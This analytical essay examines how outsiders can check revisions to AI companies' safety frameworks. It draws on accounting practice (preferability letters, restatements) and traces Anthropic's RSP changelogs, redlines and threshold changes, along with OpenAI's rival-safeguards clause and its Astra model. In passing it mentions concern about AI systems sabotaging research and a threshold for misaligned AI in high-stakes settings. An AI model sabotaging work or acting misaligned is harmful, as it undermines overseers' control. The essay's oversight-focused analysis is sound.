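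The SEC's staff have enforced this requirement by objecting to changes when the company and its auditor could not show that the new method was better. Following the rest of the industry may not be enough to show this. An auditor who thinks a change is unjustified can also say so in the audit report. An archived standard from the PCAOB, which regulates American auditors, includes a model report objecting to an unjustified switch to FIFO. Because the SEC does not accept accounts whose audit report objects to the accounting principles used, an auditor's refusal to support a change can be a serious obstacle. Outsiders rarely see such refusals, presumably because a company that can't get its auditor's letter will usually drop the change before announcing it.

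The letters that companies do file show that the auditor may have made little independent judgment. PricewaterhouseCoopers agreed to Honeywell's change but wrote that "we have relied on management's determination that this change in accounting principle is preferable". It had used the same words in its letter for PPL nine years earlier. The auditor of Tristar Corporation (1995) noted that no authoritative criteria existed for preferring one acceptable method to another, and relied on management's "business judgment and planning". When Washington Gas moved from FIFO to average cost in late 2017, its auditor relied on the description in the company's report and on other information from company officials.

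Arthur Andersen (1976), then one of the largest accounting firms, petitioned the SEC over the rule, objecting that it left each firm to decide subjectively which method was preferable. An outside reviewer of a safety framework would face the same problem if there were no agreed criteria for judging one threshold better than another.

The company also pays the auditor and can look for a more obliging one. The SEC calls this opinion shopping when the company wants support for an accounting treatment that helps it hit its targets at the expense of reliable reporting. *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?* finds that after companies switched auditors, they made more and larger discretionary changes of estimate that raised profit. Companies that did so were also more likely to restate their profits downwards later. Changes of estimate don't require a preferability letter, so the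 study is evidence about auditors' independence in general. Still, it suggests that a letter is worth more if the company did not choose the auditor in order to get it.

Most preferability letters concern routine subjects, so an outsider who treated every letter as a sign of manipulation would waste a lot of time. Audit Analytics' *Trends in Preferability Letters* counts 173 letters between 2010 and 2014, nearly 44% of the total, about the date of an annual goodwill test. Goodwill is the premium a company has paid over the value of the assets it acquired. Another 58 letters dealt with valuing inventory and 53 with employee benefits.

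### Whether voluntary changes flatter profits

Many researchers have asked whether managers use voluntary changes to make their results look better, and Keune and colleagues review this research from the 1970s to 2016. One early concern was income smoothing, in which managers raise profit in weak years and lower it in strong ones to make the company look steadier. Moses (1987) studied 212 companies that made discretionary changes between 1975 and 1980, comparing the size of each change with the profit that might have been expected without it. Smoothing was associated with larger companies, bonus plans for managers, and profits that were further from expectations.

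The evidence is stronger for companies in trouble. Schwartz (1982) compared 163 companies facing possible insolvency with 163 healthy ones, and found that the troubled companies made more than twice as many voluntary changes and four times as many that raised profit. Sweeney (1994) examined 130 manufacturers that broke a debt covenant (a loan condition, such as a limit on debt relative to assets) for the first time in the 1980s, and found that they made more changes that raised profit as they approached a violation.

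Beatty and Weber (2003) came closer to showing whether borrowers change accounting methods to avoid breaching loan covenants. In some loans the lender checks the covenants using the borrower's new method, so a change can prevent a breach, while in others the lender ignores voluntary changes. Among 125 borrowers that changed methods between 1995 and 2000, those whose loans counted the new method were more likely to choose one that raised profit, but only if their loans had certain other terms.

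Borrowers also seem to pay for the freedom to change their accounting rules. Beatty, Ramesh and Weber (2002) studied 206 loans and found that borrowers paid about 0.84 percentage points less in interest, or $84,000 a year on a $10 million loan, when the lender ignored voluntary accounting changes. These lenders in effect kept judging the borrower under the old rules, even if its published accounts used new ones.

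However, researchers also found almost no sign that managers used voluntary changes to increase their bonuses. About 38% of voluntary changes between 1969 and 1988 were switches to an inventory method that assumes the newest stock sells first. When prices are rising, this method lowers reported profit but also lowers tax.

Keune and colleagues' own data for 1995 to 2013 include 604 companies that disclosed how a change affected profit. The change raised profit in 48.5% of cases and lowered it in 51.5%. This nearly even split does not rule out smoothing, which would produce changes in both directions. For the later years the researchers also measured the effect on accumulated past profits, so Honeywell's change counts as a decrease even though it kept a large loss out of future profits.

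Researchers at the University of Dayton studied accounting changes that companies made between 2004 and 2013 after disclosing a serious weakness in their financial controls. The changes appeared to be part of an effort to improve reporting, according to Financial Executives International. *The Valuation Consequences of Voluntary Accounting Changes* (Linck, Lopez and Rees, 2007) examined 518 companies and found little evidence that voluntary changes misled investors about what the companies were worth. Disclosure may not deter opportunism, however, even where investors recognize it. *A Reexamination of Changes in Accounting Policy* (Enomoto, 2015) found that Japanese companies changed policies to suit their circumstances even though the disclosures made this visible.

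The most useful recent study for framework revisions is *Do Firms Time Changes in Accounting Estimates to Manage Earnings?* (Geiger, Rabe and colleagues, 2022), which examined changes of estimate between 2006 and 2018. The sample contained 4,452 changes, of which 2,593 raised profit, according to CFO Dive. In 28.1% of the profit-raising cases, the company met its forecast only because of the change. Some of these cases would have happened by chance, but companies were also more likely to make such a change when they were further below the forecast.

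According to Cooley PubCo (2021), the researchers assumed that most of the changes were reasonable and that any manipulation lay mainly in their timing. A company could similarly hold several defensible revisions to its safety framework in reserve and adopt each one only when a model needs it. Outsiders might detect this by comparing the dates of the revisions with the models' test results, but they would miss it if they only judged each revision on its merits.

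The studies justify looking harder at changes that companies make when they are close to a limit, but not presuming that a typical change is opportunistic. A pattern across hundreds of companies also cannot establish why one company made a particular change.

### Restating a safety framework

With each revision of its safety framework, a company could publish the equivalent of a restated profit figure, showing what the old and new texts would each require of the models it has already applied the framework to. It can do so on the day of the revision, because the restatement mostly uses results the company already has, whereas testing new models against an old threshold, as suggested by the remdesivir trial, takes months to be informative.

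Suppose a company assessed a model called M in March. M scored 66% on a test of whether it could help a novice fix failed laboratory work. In September the company revises its framework.

| Rule | Old text applied to M | New text applied to M | Change for M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons threshold | 60%, so M crosses it | 75%, so M does not cross it | Weaker |
| Filters on M's answers | Required before release | Not required | Weaker |
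| Testing by outsiders | 30 days before release | Not required | Weaker |
| Security for M's weights | Must stop thieves inside and outside the company | Must stop outside thieves | Weaker |
| Public risk report | Not required | Due within 90 days | Stricter |

Someone who read only the new text would see the 75% threshold but might not know M's score or that the change affected M. The restatement shows that the company could now release M without filters or outside testing. Outsiders can then ask whether the company will keep M's existing filters and why it chose 75%. It may have a good reason for the threshold, such as a trial showing that models scoring below 75% gave novices no useful help. If M had scored 40%, it would have been below the threshold in both texts, and outsiders would have less reason to suspect that the company changed the threshold to exempt M.

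The statement should cover each rule separately, as accounting standards require for each affected line. Honeywell's change increased its total shareholders' equity by only $17 million, because an adjustment elsewhere offset a fall of almost $3.5 billion in retained earnings. A reader who saw only the total would have thought almost nothing had happened. Similarly, a company could describe M's treatment as "broadly equivalent" because M had gained a report and lost its filters.

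Restating past models under a new framework will not show every weakening. After Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, a restatement for Claude Opus 4.6 would probably have shown little loss of protection, because the company was already doing most of what the old research threshold would have demanded. It would not have shown the most important change, the narrowing of the duty to pause, because no model had yet triggered that duty.

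Accounting rules cover part of this gap by requiring disclosure when a change might affect only future years. A company could similarly include in its statement a hypothetical model that crosses every threshold before its safeguards are ready. For its rewrite, Anthropic would have stated that the old text required a pause unless the company could invoke its exception for unsafe rivals, and that the new text often allowed it to go ahead. Outsiders could have understood that without comparing two long policies.

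### Whether safety judgements can be restated

One objection is that reassessing safety takes more judgement than recalculating profit. The shop can work out its profit again from old invoices. An AI company may have to ask experts whether a model they assessed a year ago would have given "significant" help to a terrorist, under a definition written since then. Their answer may be biased by knowing how the model behaved after release, or by wanting the revision to look harmless.

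Accounts also depend on judgements, so the contrast is weaker than it seems. Companies have to estimate how long machines will last, which debts customers will pay and what assets with no market price are worth. The IASB acknowledges that such estimates are harder to make for past years, but it allows a company to leave a year unrestated only if the company cannot restate it after making "every reasonable effort", for example because it never collected the data. The company must then explain why it could not restate the year and say from when it has applied the new method.

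The IASB also forbids companies from using hindsight when restating past accounts. For example, a company correcting an error in what it owed its staff for sick leave must ignore an unusually bad influenza season that came after it approved the original accounts. If it cannot separate what it could have known then from what it learned later, it does not restate. Cydney Posner, a lawyer who summarized the American rules, notes a similar limit when restatement would depend on managers' past intentions and nobody can independently substantiate them.

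A framework restatement could work the same way. Using the test results and expert opinions it had when it assessed the model, the company would answer for each rule that it applied, that it did not apply, or that the company cannot tell. For model M, the company could fill in the first four rows of the table using only the old score and the two texts. If the new text replaced the score with a test that did not exist in March, the company could answer "cannot tell" for that threshold, give the reason, and run the new test if M was still available.

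A company might answer "cannot tell" to evade the question, but that answer is informative too. If the staff who know M best cannot say whether the new rule would have applied to it, the rule probably leaves the company a great deal of discretion over the next model. Some vagueness may be unavoidable, but outsiders should know about it when the company adopts the rule.

The objection is still partly right. Both of the shop's methods give a total profit of $2,000, because the choice of method does not change how much cash the shop takes in. A company that inflates one year's profit in this way will usually report less in another. Safety judgements have no such total. Even if M never causes harm, reviewers will not know whether 60% or 75% was the right threshold, because the absence of harm may be due to safety or luck. A restated verdict should therefore include the original test results,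 or at least enough detail for a reviewer to see how close the model came to the threshold.

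## Changelogs and marked-up comparisons of versions

To work out how a revised framework would treat an existing model, outsiders first need to know which rules changed. Anthropic publishes a changelog, which describes the changes in the company's own words, and redlines, which mark every insertion and deletion against the previous text. A comparison with the policies themselves shows that these records document most small revisions well but the largest one poorly.

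### What a change record should contain

For each changed rule, an adequate record includes the old and new wording, the date the change took effect, whether the rule became stricter or weaker, the reason, who approved the change, and how it affects the company's current models. Readers need the old wording because summaries tend to drop qualifying words. They also need the direction of the change because a company can call either a stricter or a weaker rule a "refinement."

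Anthropic's May 2025 revision (version 2.2) is a good test case for comparing versions, because it changed a single footnote about who the ASL-3 security standard had to stop from stealing model weights.

| Item | What Anthropic published about version 2.2 |
|---|---|
| Old wording | Excludes "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" |
| New wording | Excludes sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders |
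| Date | 14 May 2025 |
| Direction | Not stated; the web page calls it "a minor revision" |
| Reason | Neither group much affects the risks that the standard addresses |
| Approver | The board, under the general rule; no date or vote |
| Effect on current models | Not stated |

The edit is short, but it excludes more insiders from the standard than it seems to. Under version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), an insider fell outside the standard only if they were both highly sophisticated and under a state's control. Under version 2.2, either is enough. The standard therefore no longer covers an ordinary employee whom a foreign government is blackmailing, or a brilliant engineer acting alone.

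Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May, eight days after the change took effect. The entry's reasoning is reasonable. Besides the argument about weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reprints the older entries, explains that for automated AI research the main worry was sabotage by the AI system itself, so stolen weights mattered less. But outsiders cannot tell from the entry whether the company's security in May would have met the old wording. One sentence on current models would have told them. If the security did not meet it, the old policy would have required at least interim measures; otherwise, the change made no difference to Opus 4.

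### How redlines and changelogs fail

Software produces a redline by finding the passages that two texts share and marking everything else as deleted or inserted, so the company can't leave out an embarrassing edit. Anthropic lists redlines for five of its eight revisions: 2.2 and the four from 3.1 to 3.4. It lists none for 2.1 or for the two largest revisions, 2.0 and 3.0. Anyone can make the missing comparisons because the company keeps all nine versions online, so losing the old files would be much worse than losing the redlines.

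Redlines give every edit the same prominence, whether or not it matters. For example, Anthropic renamed one of its thresholds between April and July 2026, from "High-stakes sabotage opportunities" to "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". In a redline, the new heading looks like a new rule, but the definition under it is the same.

A redline can also make a large change look small. For example, Anthropic's duties to delay development apply only to "highly capable" models, a term that depends on the threshold for automated AI research. Editing the threshold therefore changes those duties, but they appear several pages away in text that the redline shows as unchanged. A reader has to trace the defined term through the document to see the edit's effect.

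A changelog can explain which edits matter and what their consequences are, but it can also omit edits. A reader who also has a redline, which marks every difference between the two versions, can use it to check that the changelog is complete, and can use the changelog to find which marked edits deserve attention.

### The promise that one record mentioned and another did not

In its first policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to define the fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had dropped the promise and that its version history did not make this clear.

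Anthropic keeps two version histories that differ. The one on its web page lists, under version 2.1, a new commitment to reconsider all the capability thresholds whenever the company upgrades its safeguards. It omits the promise that this commitment replaced, so a reader would think that Anthropic had only added something. A longer entry at the back of the policy document records that the company had "decided not to maintain" the promise to define each level's tests by the time it developed models at the level below. Anthropic explains there that thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels, so the promise would have added needless complexity.

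A copy of the policy archived on 2 April 2025, two days after version 2.1 took effect, already contains the longer entry with that admission. Anthropic therefore disclosed the change at least 50 days before it released Opus 4, and before journalists started asking questions.

Obsolete later amended its article to acknowledge that a redline linked from the web page discussed the change. This was probably the redline for version 2.2, since Anthropic lists none for 2.1 and the version 2.2 document reprints the earlier changelog entries. So "quietly" is about half right. Anthropic disclosed the change on the last page of the policy, but anyone who relied on the web page, where most people would look first, would have missed it. The web entry was still incomplete in copies stored on 1 July and 13 November 2026, well over a year after the article appeared.

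The longer entry leaves unclear when the promise ended, which the old wording would have settled. The March 2025 entry reads as though the promise had been in force until then, but a spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed what the safety levels meant. The October changelog does not mention the promise.

Anthropic and Obsolete also disagreed about what the company had promised. After the article appeared, Anthropic replied that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that in the 2023 version, Anthropic had promised to have both the thresholds and "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model approaching those thresholds, before training any ASL-3 model. Each was right about the version it described. If the changelog had quoted the old sentence beside the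 new one, with the version number, they would have had little to argue about.

Version 2.1 also softened a security rule. Anthropic had expected models that could automate AI research to need stronger security than ASL-3, especially if they dramatically accelerated progress. The new version split that threshold in two. It kept the expectation only for dramatic acceleration and required ASL-3 security for models that could do an entry-level researcher's job. The changelog describes the split and mentions "additional detail" on safeguards, but doesn't disclose that the security requirement for one of the new thresholds was weaker than before.

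Obsolete proposed that Anthropic flag any change significant enough to need the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. That would not work as written, because the policy only requires the company to consult the trust, and it requires this for every change, even corrected typos. A better rule would be to flag every change that weakens the policy, however minor the company thinks it is.

### A rewrite with a two-sentence entry

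In its two-sentence changelog entry for version 3.0 (February 2026), Anthropic calls the update a comprehensive rewrite and links to a summary of the changes and the reasoning behind them. On the web page, it also mentions two additions, Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. Neither entry mentions the end of the unconditional duty to pause, the most disputed change Anthropic has made to the policy.

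The missing redline has a fair excuse. When a company rewrites a document from scratch, a mechanical comparison strikes out nearly all the old text and underlines nearly all the new, so it wouldn't help readers. But the company can instead list each old commitment and state whether it kept, changed or dropped it. The table below does this for some of the lesser-known commitments, using the texts of versions 2.1, 2.2 and 3.4.

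| Subject | Before the rewrite | Version 3.4 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons thresholds | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological | Weaker |
| Cyberattacks | Continuing assessment, with tests of new models | No equivalent | Weaker |
| Emergencies | Procedures and drills for pausing training, stolen weights and severe jailbreaks | No equivalent | Weaker |
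| US government | Anthropic notifies it when a model needs more than ASL-2 protection | No equivalent | Weaker |
| Publishing a revised policy | Before it takes effect | On or before the day it takes effect | Weaker |
| Reports of violations | Staff report to the Responsible Scaling Officer | Staff may also report to an executive outside that officer's team | Stricter |
| Outside check on procedures | About once a year | About once a year | Unchanged |

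The entries for versions 3.1 to 3.4 mention none of these changes, so they probably all date from February. Some may matter little. Anthropic may still hold the drills and test its models for hacking, and it now addresses some legal duties in separate documents. But it could stop doing anything in the first four rows without breaking the RSP, and a reader of the changelog would not know that it had ever promised to do it.

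Two outsiders, Williams and Freund, partly filled the gap by publishing their own account of how version 3.0 differed from its predecessors. But such work takes expertise, and theirs came after the policy was in force. Anthropic's staff had presumably already compared the new version with the old one, if only to brief the directors who approved the change, and publishing that comparison would have taken the company almost no extra work.

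### Two redefinitions of one threshold

Anthropic redefined its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July. It described the April revision slightly differently in two places. On the web page, it announced "two minor updates" and said neither significantly changed the substance. In the policy's changelog, it listed three changes and called them "mostly clarificatory", but conceded that the new threshold involved "some substantive changes" to better fit the original intent.

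The three wordings set different tests:

- Under version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.
- Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the historical pace. Progress had to be twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, plausibly because of automation. The company also added a separate trigger, for models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
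- Version 3.4 kept the separate trigger but made the test of speed harder to meet. Progress must now be twice as fast as it would be without AI and also twice the fastest sustained pace that Anthropic has seen without it.

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's framework gives an example that measures progress by effective scale. Anthropic estimated that computing power had grown 4.2-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, better algorithms had made it 2.8 times as effective, and refinements after the main training had added a factor of 3. Multiplying these gives about 35-fold growth a year (4.2 × 2.8 × 3). Two years of such growth compressed into one would be 35 × 35 = 1,225-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

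Suppose 35-fold was also the fastest sustained pace before AI began to help. Suppose also that progress would by now have slowed to 10-fold a year without AI, but is 150-fold with it.

| Version | Growth needed in one year | Does 150-fold growth cross the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 35 × 35 = 1,225 | No |
| 3.1 | 10 × 10 = 100 | Yes |
| 3.4 | 100 and 1,225 | No |

In this example, AI has more than doubled the rate of progress, and the field is moving about 40% faster than its previous peak. These facts meet the threshold in the April version but not in the February or July versions.

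The July entry justifies the change only for progress that is steady or slowing, but the new wording also excludes progress that is speeding up, unless the pace has doubled from its earlier peak. Anthropic also narrowed the wording by requiring that the trend seem likely to lead to greater acceleration. In April, it was enough that the trend "could lead" to it.

Outsiders can therefore tell from the text alone that the July change is a weakening, whether or not they believe Anthropic's account of what the threshold was for. Anything that meets the new test of speed would also have met the April one, but not vice versa.

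The web page left out one of April's three changes. The changelog describes this change as concerning "how we use internal feedback on Risk Reports". In version 3.0, "separate internal reviewers" had to comment on each draft report. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises only to solicit comprehensive internal feedback, which it may use to improve the report. Later changelog entries do not mention the subject, so the word "separate" probably disappeared in April. If so, the entry left out the change in who must give feedback. That change was worth mentioning because people who did not write a report are more likely to find its mistakes.

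### The smaller revisions of 2026

Version 3.2, of April 2026, is the only revision in the series that clearly made the policy stricter throughout. Anthropic previously had only to consult the trust when choosing outside reviewers, but now needs its approval. This is also the only entry that gives no reason. Companies may feel less need to explain a change that nobody will object to, but a reason would still help outsiders. For example, if the trustees had asked for these powers, that would be some evidence of their influence.

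In May, with version 3.3, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Comparing the two texts shows that the threshold became stricter in one respect and looser in another. It is stricter because it now covers harm comparable to Covid-19 or worse, rather than only weapons with the potential for damage far beyond that of Covid-19. It is looser because a model that could "significantly help" a capable team no longer meets it. The model must now substitute for a world-leading specialist, so that a well-funded team could carry the work through from design to use.

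A model that gives such a team significant help with a single difficult stage of an exceptionally deadly weapon crosses the old threshold but not the new one. The reverse is true of a model that could replace the specialist entirely, but only for a weapon about as deadly as Covid-19. Anthropic may have been right to worry more about the second model, but its changelog does not mention that the new threshold covers the second and no longer covers the first.

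In the same entry, Anthropic says it "refined" its approach to reports on individual models. Under version 3.0, the company had to publish an analysis when it released a model significantly more capable than any in its latest Risk Report. Under version 3.4, it compares the new model with every model whose risks it has analysed in public, including in the documents that accompany a release. If Anthropic releases a series of models, each slightly better than the last, the duty may now never apply, even if the latest is far better than anything in the Risk Report. This is sensible only if each release came with a good analysis, because otherwise Anthropic could satisfy the policy with thin ones.

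The July entry is the most informative of the series. Anthropic lists five changes and gives substantial reasons for three of them. It explains, for instance, that fully unredacted Risk Reports will go to at least 200 employees rather than all regular-clearance staff, because some of the information is too sensitive for a growing company to share so widely. It also notes that its previous report already met a new rule on disclosing redactions, which is the only time in these entries that the company compares a new rule with its existing practice.

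Another July change lets Anthropic choose a cut-off date for its Risk Reports up to 30 days before publication, so that staff don't have to rush to include recent events. Previously, each report had to cover every model in public use on the day of publication. The next report, published on 14 August, used a cut-off of 15 July, the earliest date allowed. A model released between those dates could wait for the following report, unless it was capable enough to need its own analysis.

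| Version | Redline listed | Reason given | Direction | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | No | Yes | Mixed | Dropped promise missing from the web page |
| 2.2 | Yes | Yes | Weaker | Whether existing security met the old rule |
| 3.0 | No | By link | Mostly weaker, with new duties | Every dropped commitment |
| 3.1 | Yes | In part | Mixed | Loss of "separate" reviewers |
| 3.2 | Yes | No | Stricter | The reason |
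| 3.3 | Yes | Brief | Mixed | Which parts became easier to satisfy |
| 3.4 | Yes | Mostly | Mostly weaker, one rule stricter | How much the new threshold excludes |

None of the seven entries gives the date of the board's vote or the trust's advice, though these would be easy to add. In most entries, Anthropic is also reluctant to say that a change weakens the framework, although readers would struggle to work out the direction themselves only for the February rewrite.

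### Monitoring from outside

All of this assumes that the files on Anthropic's website are the ones it originally published. A company could in principle correct an old changelog entry or replace an old policy without leaving a trace. Outsiders can guard against this by keeping copies. Web archives store dated copies of public pages, and software can compare each new copy with the last and alert someone to any changes.

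The November 2026 copy of Anthropic's version history has new entries for July and August that are not in the July copy. The older entries, which go back to October 2024, are the same in both, including Anthropic's awkward admission of 10 February 2026 about the AI research threshold. This is modest evidence that Anthropic adds to its record without rewriting it. But the copies show only what was on the page on two days, so they would not reveal a change that Anthropic made in August and reversed in October.

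Archives are also better at proving that something existed than that it did not. The copy from 2 April 2025 proves that the changelog listed the dropped promise by then, but it can't show that the entry was missing on 31 March, when the version took effect. That would require a copy from 31 March itself, so a monitor that stores pages every day is far more useful than one that stores them occasionally.

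Frequent monitoring also produces many false alarms. Anthropic replaced the version 2.1 file within two weeks of publishing it, without changing the version number or the effective date. The copy of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) stored on 13 April corrects page numbers in the table of contents and removes a stray link to a Google document. Its table of contents also no longer lists the changelog. An automatic alert that "Changelog" had been deleted would sound damning, but the changelog itself was still at the back, with the same wording.

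Web pages are worse, because a site may change its menus or links to related articles at any time. Suppose a monitor watches twelve frameworks, and each page has a cosmetic edit every month and a real revision twice a year. The monitor will raise 144 false alarms and 24 true ones a year, so only one alert in seven will matter. Comparing only the main text would remove most of the false alarms. Somebody still has to read the remaining alerts, because a filter that ignored small changes would have discarded the footnote edit that created version 2.2.

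### Former safety goals

Anthropic can change the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap more freely than it can change its RSP. If a goal disappears, it could have been met, abandoned or replaced by an easier one, and readers could not tell which from the current Roadmap alone.

Anthropic has promised to keep past Roadmaps available, and it maintains a public archive of former goals. It must also discuss changes to the Roadmap and any missed goals in its Risk Reports. In April it announced that it had achieved two goals, finishing an internal report on how different data retention rules could improve its safeguards and launching a set of ambitious security research projects. It replaced the second goal with more detailed ones for the projects now under way.

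The old wording matters because launching a project is much easier than completing one. The RSP describes the company's plan to "resource and complete" these projects. Someone who saw only the announcement might think that Anthropic had delivered better security, when it had met a goal to begin the work. With the former goal preserved, an outsider can see that the company did what it had committed to do by then, and can check later whether the new goals require results.

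The archive can't show changes to the redacted parts of Anthropic's Roadmap, because Anthropic shows the full version only to its staff, directors and trustees. If Anthropic weakened a redacted goal, outsiders would have to rely on one of those people to object.

### From what changed to why

With complete texts and independently dated copies, outsiders can establish what changed, in which direction and by what date, without trusting the company. But the reasons given in a changelog are only the company's statements, and some would fit almost any change. On its web page, Anthropic justified both the May threshold, which moved in both directions, and the July threshold, which became harder to cross, as better tracking "the threat model of concern".

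The date of a revision can raise suspicion but is seldom enough to confirm or dispel it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy relaxed a standard eight days before the company first needed it, which looks bad. But if a company releases models frequently, its policy revisions will fairly often fall shortly before a release by chance. If it released a model every 60 days and revised its policy on random days, each revision would have an 8 in 60 chance of falling within the eight days before a release. Over eight revisions, the chance of at least one falling in that window would be 1 − (52/60)⁸, or about 68%.

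The case against version 2.2 is a little stronger than that calculation suggests, because the revision changed the same standard the release depended on. That connection could also be innocent, since staff preparing to apply a standard for the first time are likely to notice its faults. The changelog, the redline and every archived copy would look the same either way. The evidence that could distinguish the two explanations is inside Anthropic: an assessment of its security against the old footnote, dated before 14 May, and the messages in which someone first proposed changing the footnote.

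## Advance notice, pre-announced conditions and legal deadlines

If Anthropic had published its footnote edit on 14 May 2025 with a 30-day delay, the new wording would have taken effect on 13 June, 22 days after the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic would have had to meet the old security standard at launch, use interim measures or wait. Outsiders would have had little reason to suspect it of relaxing a rule to release a model, and they would not have needed to see its internal messages. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises such notice, and California's law lets a company publish a change up to 30 days after making it.

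### Before, on the day or afterwards

Advance notice of a change gives people time to act before it takes effect. Researchers can point out mistakes, staff and customers who relied on the old rule can make other plans, and anyone can ask the directors to reconsider, though the company may ignore them all. If the company publishes the change on the day it takes effect, people know which rule applies but can object only after it is in force. Later disclosure mainly helps people reconstruct what happened, and until then they go on believing that the company follows the old rule.

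Advance notice also gives outsiders evidence, because they can keep a dated copy of the published text. If Anthropic had published version 3.0 of the RSP on 25 January 2026, 30 days before it took effect, everyone would have known that the text predated Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February. To show that it also predated the raid on Venezuela, Anthropic would have had to publish it more than 52 days before it took effect. If the text had changed between publication and adoption, outsiders could have compared the two versions to see exactly what changed during the dispute.

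Versions 2.1 and 2.2 of the RSP required Anthropic to publish a revised policy before any change took effect. They set no minimum notice period, so Anthropic could publish a change an hour before it took effect, but not at the same moment. Version 2.2 was still in force when Anthropic published version 3.0 in February, and version 3.0 took effect the same day. Anthropic broke its commitment if the new policy applied from the start of that day, but arguably kept it if the policy applied only from the moment of publication or later. Outsiders cannot tell which happened, because the effective date does not include a time. The current wording, which probably dates from version 3.0, requires publication "prior to or on" the effective date, so Anthropic may now publish a change at any hour of the day it takes effect.

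On 24 March, Anthropic published a smaller change, an update to its policy on reporting violations of the RSP. Staff had received the update in February, 24 to 51 days earlier. The delay probably did no harm, because the update gave staff more ways to report a violation. But the RSP's rule on publication covers only the RSP, so Anthropic could also delay publishing a less welcome change to a supporting policy.

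Companies also announce upcoming changes without publishing the text. Anthropic has promised a policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise its framework but gave no date. Outsiders can respond to such announcements with suggestions, but the announcements aren't evidence that the company had settled the content, because it can still write the text in response to later pressure.

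### Conditions announced in advance

Companies sometimes say in advance what would lead them to change their safety frameworks. If the condition is specific and outsiders can see that it has been met, the announcement is probably the strongest public sign that the change was planned, because the company committed itself before it knew when it would want the change.

If a pre-announced condition holds when a company revises its framework, that is stronger evidence that the company is following its plan when the condition was unlikely to hold anyway. Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that the company is following its plan or that it is giving in to pressure and using the condition as an excuse. A company following its plan revises only when the condition holds. A company under pressure revises when the pressure comes, whether or not the condition holds. If the condition has a 10%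 chance of holding at that time, finding that it holds raises the probability that the company is following its plan from 50% to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.1), or about 91%. If the chance is 90%, the probability rises only to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.9), or about 53%.

The most important conditions in existing frameworks concern careless rivals. METR's 2023 proposal for such frameworks suggested an exception for this situation, and Anthropic's old policy had one. OpenAI added one to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, and that version appears to still be in force.

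| | Anthropic, versions 2.1 and 2.2 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | A rival develops or releases a model at "High" or "Critical" without comparable safeguards |
| Standard of proof | None stated | OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" it |
| Test of risk | The rival's conduct seriously endangers the world | Lowering safeguards does not meaningfully increase the overall risk |
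| Public statement | Acknowledge the overall danger | Acknowledge the adjustment |
| Lowest level allowed | None stated | More protective than the rival |
| Further duty | Press the US government to regulate | Share information showing that its safeguards are still more protective |

OpenAI's clause is the stricter of the two, mainly because it sets a floor. If safeguards were scored out of ten, with OpenAI at 8 and a rival that releases a dangerous model at 2, OpenAI could lower its score to anything above 2. The rival couldn't then use a similar clause to go lower, because OpenAI's safeguards would still be better than its own. The floor therefore prevents companies from undercutting each other in turn, but its level depends on the most careless developer in the industry.

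Outsiders could check whether OpenAI had acknowledged an adjustment and shared its information, but the other conditions would be much harder to check. The clause covers models that a rival has developed but not released, and OpenAI would rarely have good evidence about those. OpenAI's announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, mentions only released systems, so someone who read it without the framework would think the clause applies more narrowly than it does. The word "meaningfully" is also vague. Five companies could each decide in turn that their own contribution to the danger is too small to matter, even though the combined danger may be large.

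OpenAI may be able to weaken its safeguards without invoking the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, judges whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose and the safeguards on them. A rival's careless release could therefore lead the group to accept weaker safeguards under the ordinary procedure. OpenAI could then argue that it had not adjusted its requirements and had nothing to announce.

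Some published conditions are so broad that a company could cite them to justify nearly any change. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that the company wrote to meet its legal obligations, lists factors for its regular reviews. They include changes in the law, model capabilities and safeguards, as well as industry incidents and new best practices. At least one of these has probably happened in every month of 2026. The list is a sensible agenda for a review, but it provides almost no evidence that OpenAI had planned any particular revision.

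Even a precise condition about rivals doesn't remove competitive pressure. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards because a competitor had released an unsafe model, it would be following a published plan but also giving in to that pressure. The clause gives people fair warning, but it specifies only when OpenAI could lower its safeguards, not which ones or by how much. Outsiders would still need to ask how OpenAI chose those details.

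### A revision that OpenAI had foreseen

OpenAI's framework contains another condition, which has since been tested. In April 2025 the company wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached "Critical", the higher of its two thresholds. OpenAI did not promise to do this, but anyone could check whether it did.

On the evening of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability at cyberattacks in its unreleased model Astra. It disclosed this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August it announced that it would revise its safety framework. It classed Astra as Critical on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), and released the model on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised framework in those four weeks or since.

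OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the steps the company took in the meantime: a two-week pause in one kind of training for models intended for release, an indefinite hold on the largest planned run, and stricter isolation for any work involving Astra. But OpenAI's written rules for a Critical model were still the ones it had drafted before it had such a model, and it had expected to improve them before that point.

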